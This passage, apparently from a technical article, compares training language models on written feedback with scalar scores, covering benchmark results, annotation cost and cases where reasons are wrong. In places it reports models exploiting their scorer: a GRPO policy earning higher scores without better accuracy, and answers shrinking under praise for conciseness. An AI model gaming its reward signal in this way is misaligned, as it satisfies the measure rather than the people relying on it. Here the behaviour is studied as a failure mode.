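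Training on written feedback from the language model GPT-5-nano averaged 38.7% on five maths benchmarks, against 38.4% for GRPO with scores from the same model. On three tests of general reasoning, it averaged 47.8%, against 47.5% for the best method that used scores. Written feedback therefore matched scores here but didn't clearly beat them. GPT-5-nano scored the GRPO policy's answers higher than those of the policy trained on written feedback, although they were no more accurate. This suggests that training on written feedback did less to exploit the scorer.

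The policy learned what the comments meant. After the first stage of training, it solved 68.5% of the MATH500 problems when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. A comment that mentioned unnecessary code raised the share of answers containing code from 23% to 74%.

The method is closer to a scalar reward than it looks. If training works perfectly, the policy's probability of giving answer y is

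π(y) = π₀(y) · P(comment | y) / Z

where P(comment | y) is the probability that answer y would receive the chosen comment. This is the ideal RLHF policy from earlier, with β at 1 and a reward of log P(comment | y), as Luo and colleagues show. The words let the developer choose among many rewards after training, but each choice still acts as a single number.

In the medicines example, the starting policy gave answers like A 10% of the time and answers like B 30% of the time. Suppose people call 10% of the A answers and 80% of the B answers "friendly and well laid out". Asking the model for an answer that deserves this comment raises the ratio of B to A from 3 to 24. If people say "warns of the interaction" about most A answers and never about B, asking for an answer that deserves that comment removes B. The developer can choose which comment to ask for only because the comments recorded people's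 reasons, but still has to choose the right one.

Training on written praise can also lead a model to optimize for a surface feature that the praise clearly specifies. When the requested comments mentioned conciseness, answers became shorter with each round and training became unstable, probably because short answers earned more praise for being concise. Removing the comments about length stopped this.

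### The cost of writing it down

A click takes a second and a useful explanation takes much longer, but the difference matters less when the rater spends a long time reading. Suppose a rater needs three minutes to read two answers and another two to write 50 words about them. A label with reasons then takes about 1.7 times as long as one without, so it saves time if it reduces the number of labels needed by more than 40%. Ye and Benton found a larger reduction, but their expert was a language model that wrote long critiques, so we can't tell from their study how long people would take.

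The extra effort of written feedback is a bigger problem when it comes from a product's users. They have already read the answer for their own purposes, so a thumbs-up takes almost no effort, while nearly all the work of writing a reason is extra. Many users won't write one, and those who do may not be typical.

Even casual comments can be useful for training. Luo and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to write feedback in two styles, one like a professional reviewer's and one like a user's casual remarks. In a lighter version of their training, the model's average score on the maths benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 35.3% with the reviewer's style and to 32.8% with the user's. A developer could therefore collect many casual comments and pay reviewers only for the most important cases, but the test didn't include the jokes, contradictions and mistakes of real users.

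Language models can also extend a small set of human critiques to more data, as the Alibaba team did by predicting its bonus for data without them. The predictor needed regular retraining because its accuracy otherwise declined as the reward model's critiques changed. Using the bonus only for data with human critiques worked worse than using no bonus. Predicting the bonus and comparing critiques made each training step take 17% to 26% longer.

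### When the reason is wrong

An annotator's written reason may not be the real one, because people can choose first and look for a justification afterwards. An annotator who liked B's friendly tone might write that B "explains things more clearly", and a model trained on that comment would learn to associate B's style with clarity. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators rated both answers on five qualities before choosing between them and explaining the choice, so they may have written some justifications to fit the ratings. Justifying choices afterwards may explain some of the mismatches that Movva's team found between annotators' explanations and the patterns in their choices. Experiments in which a language model writes the feedback can't show how often people do this.

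A user can also sincerely give a false reason. Suppose a user believes that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and the assistant correctly says that it doesn't. A thumbs-down makes that answer a little less likely without identifying which part the user disliked. If the user writes, "No, muscle does turn into fat," SDPO's teacher, given that reply, may lower the probability of exactly the words that were right. More precise feedback can teach a model a user's mistake as efficiently as it teaches a correction. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO may not learn from misleading feedback, and they leave open whether it can improve answers that no program can check.

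Some methods guard against bad comments by scoring the revised answers they lead to. Song and colleagues reinforce a revised answer only if it gets a higher reward than the first attempts did on average, so a comment that leads to a wrong solution does little harm when a program can check the solution. For an open question, the reward has to come from a person or a language model. If that judge prefers friendly answers, a revision that adds warmth and drops a warning will count as an improvement, even if the comment asked for neither change.
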